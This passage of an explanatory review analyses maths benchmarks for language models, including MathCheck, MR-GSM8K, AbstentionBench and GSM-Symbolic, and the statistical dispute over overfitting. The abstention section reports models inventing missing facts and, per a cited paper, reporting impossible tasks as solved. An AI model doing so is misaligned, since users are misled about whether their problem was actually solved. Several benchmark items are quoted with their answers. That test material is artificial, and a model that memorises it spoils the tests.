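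This makes comparisons between specialised and general models doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, scored 76.9 on solving, close to DeepSeek-Math RL, and 65.8, 77.2 and 64.0 on the judging tasks. Its large advantage in judging may come partly from a prompt that let it write longer working. Comparing the DeepSeek-Math versions with each other is safer because they all received examples, though examples may help a base model and hinder one that has already learned to write out solutions.

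### General models that solve well and judge badly

As a general-purpose chat model, Qwen1.5 72B was tested without examples in its prompt, but it still shows the same pattern as the mathematics models. It scored 31.9 on outcome judging, slightly below the score for always giving the same answer. It probably gave the same verdict almost every time, or often failed to give a usable one. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its developers had optimised it for solving. They suspect the same of Claude 3 Haiku and Phi-3-Medium, which also solve much better than they judge, and suggest that these models may have been tuned too closely to the original benchmarks.

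Haiku scored 49.9 on answerable judging and 44.3 on outcome judging, no better than guessing, but 56.0 on process judging, where guessing would score about 22. GPT-3.5-Turbo has a similar profile, with 48.3 on outcome judging and 59.5 on process judging. A model that can find the first wrong step more than half the time should often be able to tell that a solution is wrong. But every solution in process judging is wrong, so the model never has to decide whether there is a mistake. In outcome judging it does, and both models may be accepting most solutions. This would be a serious fault in a grader, but it has little to do with whether the model has seen GSM8K.

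Qwen's process score of 35.1 is much lower, so a tendency to accept solutions explains less of its result. It is more reasonable to suspect narrow training in Qwen's case, although the scores alone don't establish it.

### Geometry

On the geometry problems, models usually score higher on judging than on solving, which makes it harder to treat a gap between the two as a sign of overfitting.

| Model | Overall | Problem solving | Answerable judging | Outcome judging | Process judging |
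|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 57.5 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 61.4 | 60.0 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 71.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.7 | 54.2 | 71.0 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.8 | 45.0 | 75.1 | 50.6 | 56.7 |
| CogVLM2 19B | 24.6 | 7.9 | 26.4 | 46.3 | 17.9 |

Problem solving was the lowest of the four scores for 14 of the 17 models tested on geometry, but for only 2 of the 26 tested on text problems. GPT-4o scored 95.0 on both solving and answerable judging in the text version, but in geometry it scored 18 points lower on solving than on answerable judging.

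GPT-4o scored 75.5 at judging whether geometry problems had enough information, but it solved only 57.5% of the problems. The ordinary explanation is that the problems were hard for it and a yes/no question is easier to get right by luck, not that it was overtrained on judging. If a model recognises the right label for a share *k* of the items and guesses the rest, it scores about *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 75.5 means that *k* is roughly 51%. Once guessing is taken into account, GPT-4o was no better at judging than at solving. A missing fact may also be visible in the text of the question, whereas solving usually requires reading the diagram correctly.

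The same reasoning applies to the text problems, where the difficulty of the seed problems partly determines whether judging or solving looks harder. Guessing lifts judging scores above solving scores on difficult problems, but it adds comparatively little when most models can solve the problems, so judging then looks harder. To show that a particular model has been trained too narrowly, a tester would have to compare the gap between its judging and solving scores with that of other models on the same items, as Zhou and colleagues do with DeepSeek-Math and its base version.

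One geometry result is better evidence of overfitting, and it involves no judging. InternVL-1.5, an open model, solved 40.0% of the original problems but averaged only 22.1% over all four versions, which means it solved about 16% of the variants. The task is the same in all four versions, so neither guessing nor a preferred label can explain the drop. Some of the variants may be harder than the originals, but a drop from 24 problems out of 60 to about 10 is large, and most of the other models showed no similar drop in their overall scores. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 65.2 on the original problems and 67.0 on the reworded ones.

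### MathCheck and newer models

In 2026 the test had a partial second life. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, gave four models the original and reworded solving problems from MathCheck-GSM, and counted the problems on which a model got both versions right. They then removed four rewordings that they considered faulty and counted again. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of problems:

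| Model | Both right, out of 129 | Both right, out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 (98.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 (95.2%) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 (96.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 (96.0%) |

All four models are close to the top of the scale, which is a more useful finding than their order. Thomas and Thomas emphasise that the removal drops GPT-4o from second place to fourth, but the reordering depends on only three problems, and the last three models end up one problem apart.

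The four removed items may also not all have been faulty. An automatic rule selected them because all four models solved the original question and at least three failed the rewording. In one item, the original has 0.5 hours a day and the answer is 10 × 0.5 × 7 = 35. The rewording has 30 minutes a day, and all four models answered 2,100, which is 35 hours in minutes, so this item does look faulty. In another, three models gave the distance of a throw (1,200 feet) instead of how far outside a certain range it lands (200 feet), while GPT-4o answered correctly. This could equally be a fair question that three models misread, in which case removing it denies GPT-4o credit for a correct answer.

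Thomas and Thomas also read 40 of the rewordings and found four errors that the rule had missed. In one original problem, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times Grace's weight of 125 pounds, or 498 pounds. The rewording is so garbled that its most literal reading gives 998, but the models still gave the expected answer. They may have inferred the intended meaning or memorized the answer from GSM8K. The human check missed these errors, as it did the one in the ping-pong problem, so a model that reads carefully may not be able to score 100.

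This test left out the checklist's judging tasks, and none of the four models is a dedicated reasoning model. For reasoning models, the best guide to the full test is still o1-preview's score of 93.2 from 2024. That left less than 7 points to gain, some of them on faulty items, so the strongest models of 2026 would probably have similar scores near the top. They may also have seen the items in training, because PremiLab-Math, the university group that hosts the dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, last updated it on 12 July 2024.

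A model could score near the ceiling on MathCheck's judging tasks without being good at judging mathematics in general. Every wrong solution in process judging ends in a wrong answer, so a model can use the answer as a sign that the solution contains an error. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) measured how much this matters for four models built to judge solutions. They caught between 69.5% and 93.8% of flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 41.6% to 67.8% of those that ended in the right one. They did worst on solutions that left out necessary reasoning, catching only 18% to 49%.

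Models also have much more room to improve on harder mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), models judge whether machine-written proofs are valid. The stricter of its two scores also requires them to explain the verdict and locate any error as an expert would. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 on this measure. The average score was 9.0 points lower than when only the verdict counted, because models sometimes reached the right verdict for a wrong or incomplete reason.

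## Other tests of one concept in several task formats

Other researchers have found models that solve problems better than they judge solutions, on both school problems and much harder ones. Their tests show in more detail than MathCheck's how models fail at judging, and some of these failures have little to do with mathematics.

### Marking solutions to school problems

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the model grade step-by-step solutions to GSM8K problems. The model decides whether each solution is correct and, if not, names the first wrong step and explains the error. The test has 2,999 problems with solutions. Some problems are unchanged, some require a computer program, and some give the answer but hide one of the numbers. MetaMath-7B, a small mathematics model, wrote the solutions, about half of which are wrong.

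MR-GSM8K's trained annotators checked the reasoning as well as the answer, which makes its marking stricter than MathCheck's outcome judging. In one example, a customer pays $4,000 for phones that cost $3,500, and the solution subtracts 4,000 from 3,500 and writes the result as 500. Under MathCheck, this would be correct because the change is $500, but under MR-GSM8K's rules the backwards subtraction makes it wrong.

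The overall score, called MR-Score, has three parts. The first is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the model's verdicts match those of the annotators. If the model accepts *a* correct solutions and *c* flawed ones, and rejects *b* flawed solutions and *d* correct ones, then

MCC = (*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

Perfect marking gives 1, and guessing gives about 0. A model that accepts everything also gets 0. The other two parts are the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step, and the share in which it also explains the error correctly. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce the published totals:

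MR-Score = 0.2 × MCC + 0.3 × step + 0.5 × explanation,

with a negative MCC counted as 0. Zeng and colleagues chose the weights to spread the models out, so the gaps between models depend partly on that choice. These are results in per cent for prompts without examples:

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First wrong step found | Error explained | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
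| o1-preview | 89.3 | 96.8 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5 | 91.8 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.6 | 83.0 | 38.9 | 32.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.3 | 93.8 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 51.7 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 77.3 | 52.3 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 11.6 |
| MetaMath 70B | 7.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The reasoning model o1-preview beat GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the ordinary models, by 20.2 points. Its lead shrank to 17.3 points when the prompt included three worked examples. Zeng and colleagues attribute the lead to the slow, deliberate checking that o1 models do before they answer. That is plausible, but the models may differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of checking. Ordinary models have also improved at marking. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports a score of 55.6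 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that isn't trained for long reasoning.

MetaMath's result helps to explain its poor judging on MathCheck. If a model ignored the solutions but always gave a verdict, its acceptance and rejection rates would add up to about 100%, because it would reject every correct solution it didn't accept. MetaMath's two rates add up to 8%, so it must almost never have given a usable verdict. Zeng and colleagues report that the specialised models tended to answer the question instead of marking the solution. MetaMath's score is therefore almost no evidence of whether it could recognise a mistake.

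DeepSeek-Math did give verdicts, which were somewhat better than guessing. But when the prompt included three examples, it accepted only 2.4% of the correct solutions and rejected only 0.4% of the flawed ones. MathCheck's prompts for specialised models also included examples, which may partly explain DeepSeek-Math's low judging scores there.

A model's MR-Score can depend heavily on its tendency to accept or reject solutions. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5-Turbo each found the first wrong step in about a third of the flawed solutions they rejected, but GPT-3.5-Turbo has the higher MR-Score because it rejected nearly everything, including most of the correct solutions. The examples in a prompt can easily change this tendency. With the longer prompt, in which two of the three examples were correct solutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's acceptance rate for correct solutions rose from 16.3% to 59.7%, and Haiku's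 rejection rate for flawed ones fell from 51.7% to 8.1%. When Zeng and colleagues varied the number of correct examples, the verdicts shifted with it.

Zeng and colleagues argue that marking a solution takes the same basic skills as solving the problem, plus a comparison, so a model that solves well but marks badly has only a superficial grasp of mathematics. Their results support this less well than the paper suggests, because a model can also mark badly if it fails to follow an unfamiliar instruction or favours one verdict.

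### Harder problems and newer models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite pattern. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians judged whether each of the 1,860 steps was correct, and each model then marked its own steps. On most problems, the model marked a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing one.

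That comparison is a weak test, because a model that marks every step correct will agree with the mathematicians on exactly the steps it wrote correctly. Its marking rate then equals its solving rate without any checking. A fairer measure averages a model's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a model that marks everything correct scores 50. On this measure GPT-5 scored 86.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4, Claude Sonnet 4 70.6 and the older GPT-4.1 56.2. The best models of 2025 could mark difficult mathematics fairly well, while the weaker ones approved almost every step.

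The wording of the task again made a large difference. When Pandit and colleagues asked Gemini for a verdict on every step, instead of the number of the first wrong one, its score for finding the first error rose from 52.5 to 66.1. (Not every model benefited.)

Scoring rules can also create an apparent gap between solving problems and finding errors that may not be real. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 97.4% of a set of GSM8K problems but found the first error in only 4.8% of the flawed solutions. Such a low score is hard to believe of a model that did so well on competition problems. One of the paper's examples suggests that the step numbering may be responsible. The answer key numbers steps from 0. In a solution about the tangent of 315°, GPT-4 identified the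 same false sentence as the human annotator but called it step 3, while the key has step 2. If the models often counted from 1, many correct diagnoses would be scored as wrong.

The newest comparison of the two skills comes from *AdvancedMathBench*, which tested eleven models on both writing and marking university-level proofs. These are five of them, with scores in per cent:

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
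|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0 | 49.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 95.2 | 38.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved more than twice as many problems as Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker open model, but the two were almost equally good at marking proofs. On 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both the proving and marking tests, the rank correlation between proving and overall marking skill was only 0.21 (1 would mean the same order of models and 0 no relation). Better provers tended to be stricter markers. Proving skill had a correlation of 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs and −0.49 with accepting valid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated things like a conventional omission or a choice of notation as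 a real error.

These correlations are rough because they come from only eleven models and 31 problems. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), an earlier comparison of 21 models, also found that models that are better at solving problems tend to mark solutions more accurately, though the relationship was less clear on other measures of marking.

The gap has narrowed on easy material but remains on hard material. On school problems, o1-preview already gave the right verdict more than nine times out of ten in 2024. On advanced proofs, strong models of mid-2026 still accepted many invalid arguments. Those proofs were selected for being plausible and hard to judge, so error rates on ordinary proofs are probably lower.

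### Noticing that a condition is missing

One MathCheck task is to say whether a problem can be answered, and o1-preview scored 94.0 on it. In practice, a user who forgets to include a number just asks for the answer, and the model has to notice the omission while trying to solve the problem, without being told to check.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this second situation. They gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, from 20 datasets, and counted how often the models abstained. A reply counted as abstaining if it pointed out the problem, expressed uncertainty or declined to answer. One dataset consists of GSM8K problems with everything before the final question deleted. For MathCheck's robe problem, that would leave only the question of how many bolts it takes in total.

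To measure the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, the kind of material reasoning models had been trained on, although their accuracy on answerable questions rose. In one case, s1.1 made up the missing information and then solved the problem.

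Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but abstention stayed about the same on the shortened GSM8K problems and got worse on another set of unanswerable word problems.

The likely cause is training that rewards a model for finding an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, a family of models with a published version from each stage of training. The models abstained less often after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. Such training may also be why DeepSeek-Math lost its gain in answerable judging.

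The models often seem to notice the problem and answer anyway. In AbstentionBench, reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their working than in their final replies. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes the same behaviour in engineering, where a model may notice that a task is impossible and still report it as solved. This explains how a model could do well on MathCheck's direct question and badly on AbstentionBench.

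Different instructions or training can reduce the failure, as expected if it is largely a habit. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with missing facts did not lower performance on 450 hard competition problems. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention.

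Some omissions are harder to spot than others, so habit isn't the whole explanation. *AbstentionBench* covers models from 2024 and early 2025. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) has newer results for 274 problems with missing or conflicting facts. Several models did better when a number was missing than when a qualifying phrase had been disrupted, and none did well on all six types of change. So deleting a number, as MathCheck often does, is one of the easier versions of this test.

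### Potemkin understanding

The argument for testing several task formats rests on the assumption that a person who can solve a problem can usually handle related tasks too. A teacher who sees a pupil solve the robe problem, for example, will usually assume that the pupil would notice if it left out the amount of blue fibre. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask when the same assumption is justified for a model.

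They answer that exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write wrong haikus, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake. A model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, and those questions could then miss the mistake.

In the formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant statement or example valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F*<sub>h</sub> that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\*. A person who gets the keystone questions right has therefore understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees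 with *f*\* on a keystone but differs from it elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades. A test built on keystones works for models if they can misunderstand a concept only in ways that people can.

To see whether potemkins occur, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. None of the tasks were mathematical word problems. The keystone was a correct definition, which the models gave 94.2% of the time. The models then had to apply the concept in three ways:

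| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The rates cover only concepts the model had defined correctly. The first published rate is double the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would give a rate of 1. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in this part of the study, had the lowest rate on the first task but tied for the highest on the third.

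In another experiment, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its earlier output in 32% of cases, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini, both reasoning models. A consistent but mistaken idea of each concept can't fully explain GPT-4o's result, because a model with such an idea would judge its work consistently with how it produced it.

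*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that students can memorise a definition without being able to use it, so reciting one is a poor test of understanding even for people. It also criticises the lack of a human comparison group and the doubling of rates, which makes the failures look larger. The post overcorrects by halving all three rates, when Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the first. Its author still regards the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would make fewer mistakes.

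Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They repeated the analysis with stricter keystones, which required several correct applications as well as the definition, and the models did only modestly better on further questions. They also give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make. But they did not test people on the tasks, so the claim that the pattern is inhuman rests on their judgement.

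Their logical point holds even if the rates are disputed. Success on one task is evidence of success on another only if the two are correlated in the kind of system being tested, and researchers have to measure whether this is true of models. The same applies to MathCheck, where good scores in four formats show understanding of a problem only if a model that misunderstood the problem couldn't score well in all of them.

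### How well people solve and mark

People can also be good at one task and poor at a related one. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) examines whether models that solve a question can also answer the simpler questions on which it depends. It lists three ordinary reasons why a human learner might not: a lucky guess on the main question, a careless slip on a simpler one, or a supposedly simpler question that is actually harder. All three could also cause a difference between performance at solving and at marking.

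Marking probably also takes some additional skill. Zhang and colleagues cite research on teaching in which assessing a pupil's work requires both understanding the mathematics and diagnosing the pupil's thinking. MR-GSM8K's annotators could presumably solve grade-school problems, but they still had to study a manual, watch a training video and pass a trial before marking solutions. Two people then labelled each item, and a supervisor settled their disagreements.

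Data on human markers exist mainly for harder mathematics. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the human marks that well.

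When a model and a human marker disagree, the model isn't always wrong. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of model judges disagreed with the human marker on 121 of 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5 then marked 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks. Its marks matched the human's on 22 and the panel's on 18.

These figures measure how consistently experts mark, but none of the studies had the same people both solve and mark problems. We therefore don't know how large a gap between solving and judging is normal for someone who understands the mathematics, or how much of a model's gap is evidence of poor understanding. Giving a class of pupils the MathCheck items in all four formats would be a simple way to find out.

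## Templates that change only names and numbers, and the dispute over the statistics

Asking a model to judge solutions is an indirect test for overfitting. A more direct test keeps the task the same and changes only the names and numbers in the problem, so a memorised answer will usually be wrong.

Researchers at Apple built the best-known test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, in 2024. Most of the models they tested scored lower on the changed problems than on the originals, and the researchers concluded that language models probably cannot reason logically. Critics replied that chance and harder arithmetic could explain much of the drop.

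### How a template works

A tester can turn MathCheck's robe problem (2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white) into a template by replacing the 2 with a variable, *x*, which makes the answer *x* + *x*/2 = 1.5*x*. *x* must be even so that the robe never needs half a bolt. A program can then generate versions with 4 bolts of blue (6 in total), 10 bolts of blue (15 in total) and so on.

The tester must also choose a range for *x*. Values in the thousands would make the robe unrealistic and the arithmetic harder, so a model might fail for reasons unrelated to memorising the original.

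In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 randomly chosen GSM8K test problems. In one problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62, so the tube held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. The template has slots for Sophie's name, the nephew (who can become a cousin or a brother) and all the numbers. The only condition is that the counts of the four kinds of toy add up to the total.

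The researchers checked their work in three ways:

- a program confirmed that the template's text contained none of the original values, and that those values met the template's conditions and gave the original answer;
- people read 10 random variants from each template;
- people also reread any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

They filled each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 variants in 50 sets, each a complete rewrite of the same 100 problems. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in the prompt. All the models except OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview always chose the most likely next token, so differences in each one's score from set to set come from the names and numbers, not from random choices of words.

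### What happened to the scores

These are the results for eight of the models. The spread is the standard deviation across the 50 sets, which is roughly how far a typical set's score lies from the average.

| Model | 100 original problems | Average on variants | Spread between sets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 | +1.5 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | −3.3 |
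| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | −7.9 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 3.5 | −6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | +0.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | −11.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues report that the score on the originals was above the centre of the distribution for 21 of the 25 models, often by more than one standard deviation. They suggest contamination as one explanation.

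They also say that every model's score dropped, although o1-mini and Llama 3 8B Instruct rose in the table above. They were comparing each model's score on the variants with its score on the full GSM8K test set, whereas the table uses the 100 seed problems. o1-mini scored 94.5 on the variants, which is below its 95.1 on the full set but above its 93.0 on the seed problems. The comparison with the seed problems is fairer because the variants come from them.

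In the conference version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues also give separate results for changing only the names, only the numbers, or both:

| Model | Originals | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
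| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Five of the six models did slightly better with new names, so they don't depend on the exact text of the original problems. They may still have memorised the answers, which stay the same when only the names change.

Changing only the numbers lowered the six models' scores by 2.3 points on average, and changing both names and numbers lowered them by 5.2 points. Oddly, changing the names lowered scores only when the numbers changed too. Perhaps a model still recognises the original problem when either the names or the numbers are unchanged, but the experiment doesn't test this.

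Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion, suggesting that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate the steps of solutions in their training data. They based this partly on harder versions of the test with extra clauses or irrelevant facts. They also found it striking that scores varied between sets at all, because changing a name would not affect how well a pupil who understood the mathematics did.

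Some of the published figures are probably copying errors. The results table lists seven models in both a base version and an instruct version (trained further to follow instructions). In five of the seven pairs, the two versions have the same average on the variants and the same spread, to the last printed digit, which would hardly ever happen with two different models. The largest fall in the table, 24.4 points for the base version of Gemma 7B, and the largest rise, 13.6 points for the base version of Llama 3 8B, both depend on these suspect figures.

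### How much variation to expect from chance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov challenged the analysis in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post for the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference. They began with the variation between sets. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting each of *N* questions right, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of

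√(*Np*(1 − *p*)).

For Gemma 2 9B Instruct, *N* is 100 and *p* is 0.791, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. (Neither paper includes this or the other Gemma calculations in this part, which use the model's published scores.) The observed standard deviation is 2.99 points, so Gemma's scores varied less than those of a model that was equally likely to get any question right. This is probably because every set contains the same 100 problems. A model that always solves the easy ones and always fails the hard ones would get the same score on every set.

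The drop in score from the originals to the variants matters more for the argument about overfitting. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average score on the 50 sets differed from the original score. That average has a standard error of only 2.99/√50 = 0.42 points, so Gemma's drop of 7.9 points looks enormous.

This test wrongly treats the original score as exact, although that score also comes from only 100 questions. The score on a typical set of variants is about 3 points from the average, so the same test would find a "significant" difference between that set and the others. The test also gives a highly significant result for o1-mini, whose score rose.

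A better test allows for the uncertainty in both scores. It divides the fall by its standard error to give a number called *z*, and researchers usually call a result significant if *z* is more than 1.96 in either direction. The result for Gemma depends on how many independent questions the variants count as:

- If all 5,000 variants count as independent, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13/100 + 0.791 × 0.209/5,000), or 3.4 points, and *z* is about 2.3.
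- If they count as only 100 questions, because they come from 100 templates, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13/100 + 0.791 × 0.209/100), or 5.3 points, and *z* is about 1.5.

The first calculation is too generous because 50 versions of Sophie's problem don't contain as much information as 50 different problems. Its result also depends on how the standard error is calculated. Many standard tests calculate it as if the two scores were equal, which gives a *z* of 1.9, just short of significance. The second calculation is too strict because it ignores that the originals and variants share templates, which removes some of the uncertainty.

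Another approach is to treat the original problems as a 51st set. Gemma's 87.0 is then 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the other 50, which would be unusual for an ordinary set. This suggests that the original versions of these 100 problems were easier for Gemma, but it is weaker evidence about whether the same would hold for other GSM8K problems.

Ivanova and colleagues tested each model with a standard method, Fisher's exact test. Three of the 25 models (Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1) did significantly worse on the variants, and one (Llama 3 8B) did significantly better. The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B rest on the suspicious duplicate figures, so only the other two are reliable.

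### Why 21 falls are not 21 separate findings

Even if few of the falls are individually significant, it seems unlikely that so many models would fall by chance. If each of 25 models were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 21 or more would fall in only about one in 2,200 experiments.

But the models are not independent. Many belong to the same family and share training data and methods, and some are base and instruct versions of one model. Because of the duplicate figures, the table also has at most 20 separate results for the variants. To reduce the problem, Ivanova and colleagues chose seven models, one from each family, and tested whether their scores tended to fall as a group. The *p*-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. A *p*-value of 0.047 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large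 4.7% of the time. They call this weak evidence of a real fall.

Even if the models are chosen to be unrelated, their results are still connected because every model answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happen to be easier than the variants, all the models will tend to score lower on the variants, even those that have never seen the originals.

There is some evidence that the original problems are easier than the ones generated from templates. In the template for Sophie's problem, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. The original total was 62 and the answer was 14, so the template can't produce the original problem. The automatic check missed this because it tested only whether the original values met the template's conditions, not whether they fell within these ranges.

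To estimate the effect, Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition, then calculated how often each would get all three operations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the figure was 86.6% with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% with the published ranges. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall fall of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points, and its score on the variants didn't fall. These results fit the idea that larger numbers cause the falls, but the calculation covers only one template.

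Mirzadeh and colleagues say they kept the numbers close to the originals and that models can easily handle the slightly larger ones. They checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B Instruct's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a solution has four calculations and any mistake ruins the answer, 95.7% of solutions would be free of mistakes at the first rate and 93.4% at the second. Arithmetic would then account for only about 2.3 points of Gemma's 7.9-point fall.

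### The reply from Apple's researchers

In a later revision of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reject treating each answer as a matter of chance. They offer the analogy of a pupil who knows only grade-school mathematics and is given ten grade-school problems and ten high-school problems. The pupil will get half of them right, but it would be misleading to say that the pupil has a 50% chance on every problem.

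They think a model that truly understands a problem should solve every version of it with different names, and that a model that can't solve the original should fail every version. They show that Gemma 2 9B doesn't behave this way. They accept that people sometimes make mistakes, but believe this is very rare in simple arithmetic, especially when people can work on paper.

They also concede that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues. They say they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly, and they leave readers to choose between the two views.

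The reply is right that an average score can't measure consistency, but consistency is a different question from overfitting. A model that solves nine out of ten versions of a problem is unreliable, whether or not it has seen the original. To show that the model has overfitted to the benchmark, researchers need evidence that it does better on the original than on equally difficult variants, and the statistical objections apply to that comparison.

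Their standard is also very demanding, since a single mistake is enough to show that a model or a pupil isn't a perfect reasoner. Without results from people on the same 5,000 questions, it is hard to know how much inconsistency is compatible with understanding.

### Running the test again

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the original 25 models again. They left out OpenAI's four models and one that they couldn't get to run. Their results support the suspicion about the duplicate figures:

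| Model | Published scores, originals → variants | New scores, originals → variants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 50.0 → 25.6 | 48.0 → 47.7 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 33.0 → 25.6 | 31.0 → 22.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 → 79.1 | 69.0 → 61.1 |
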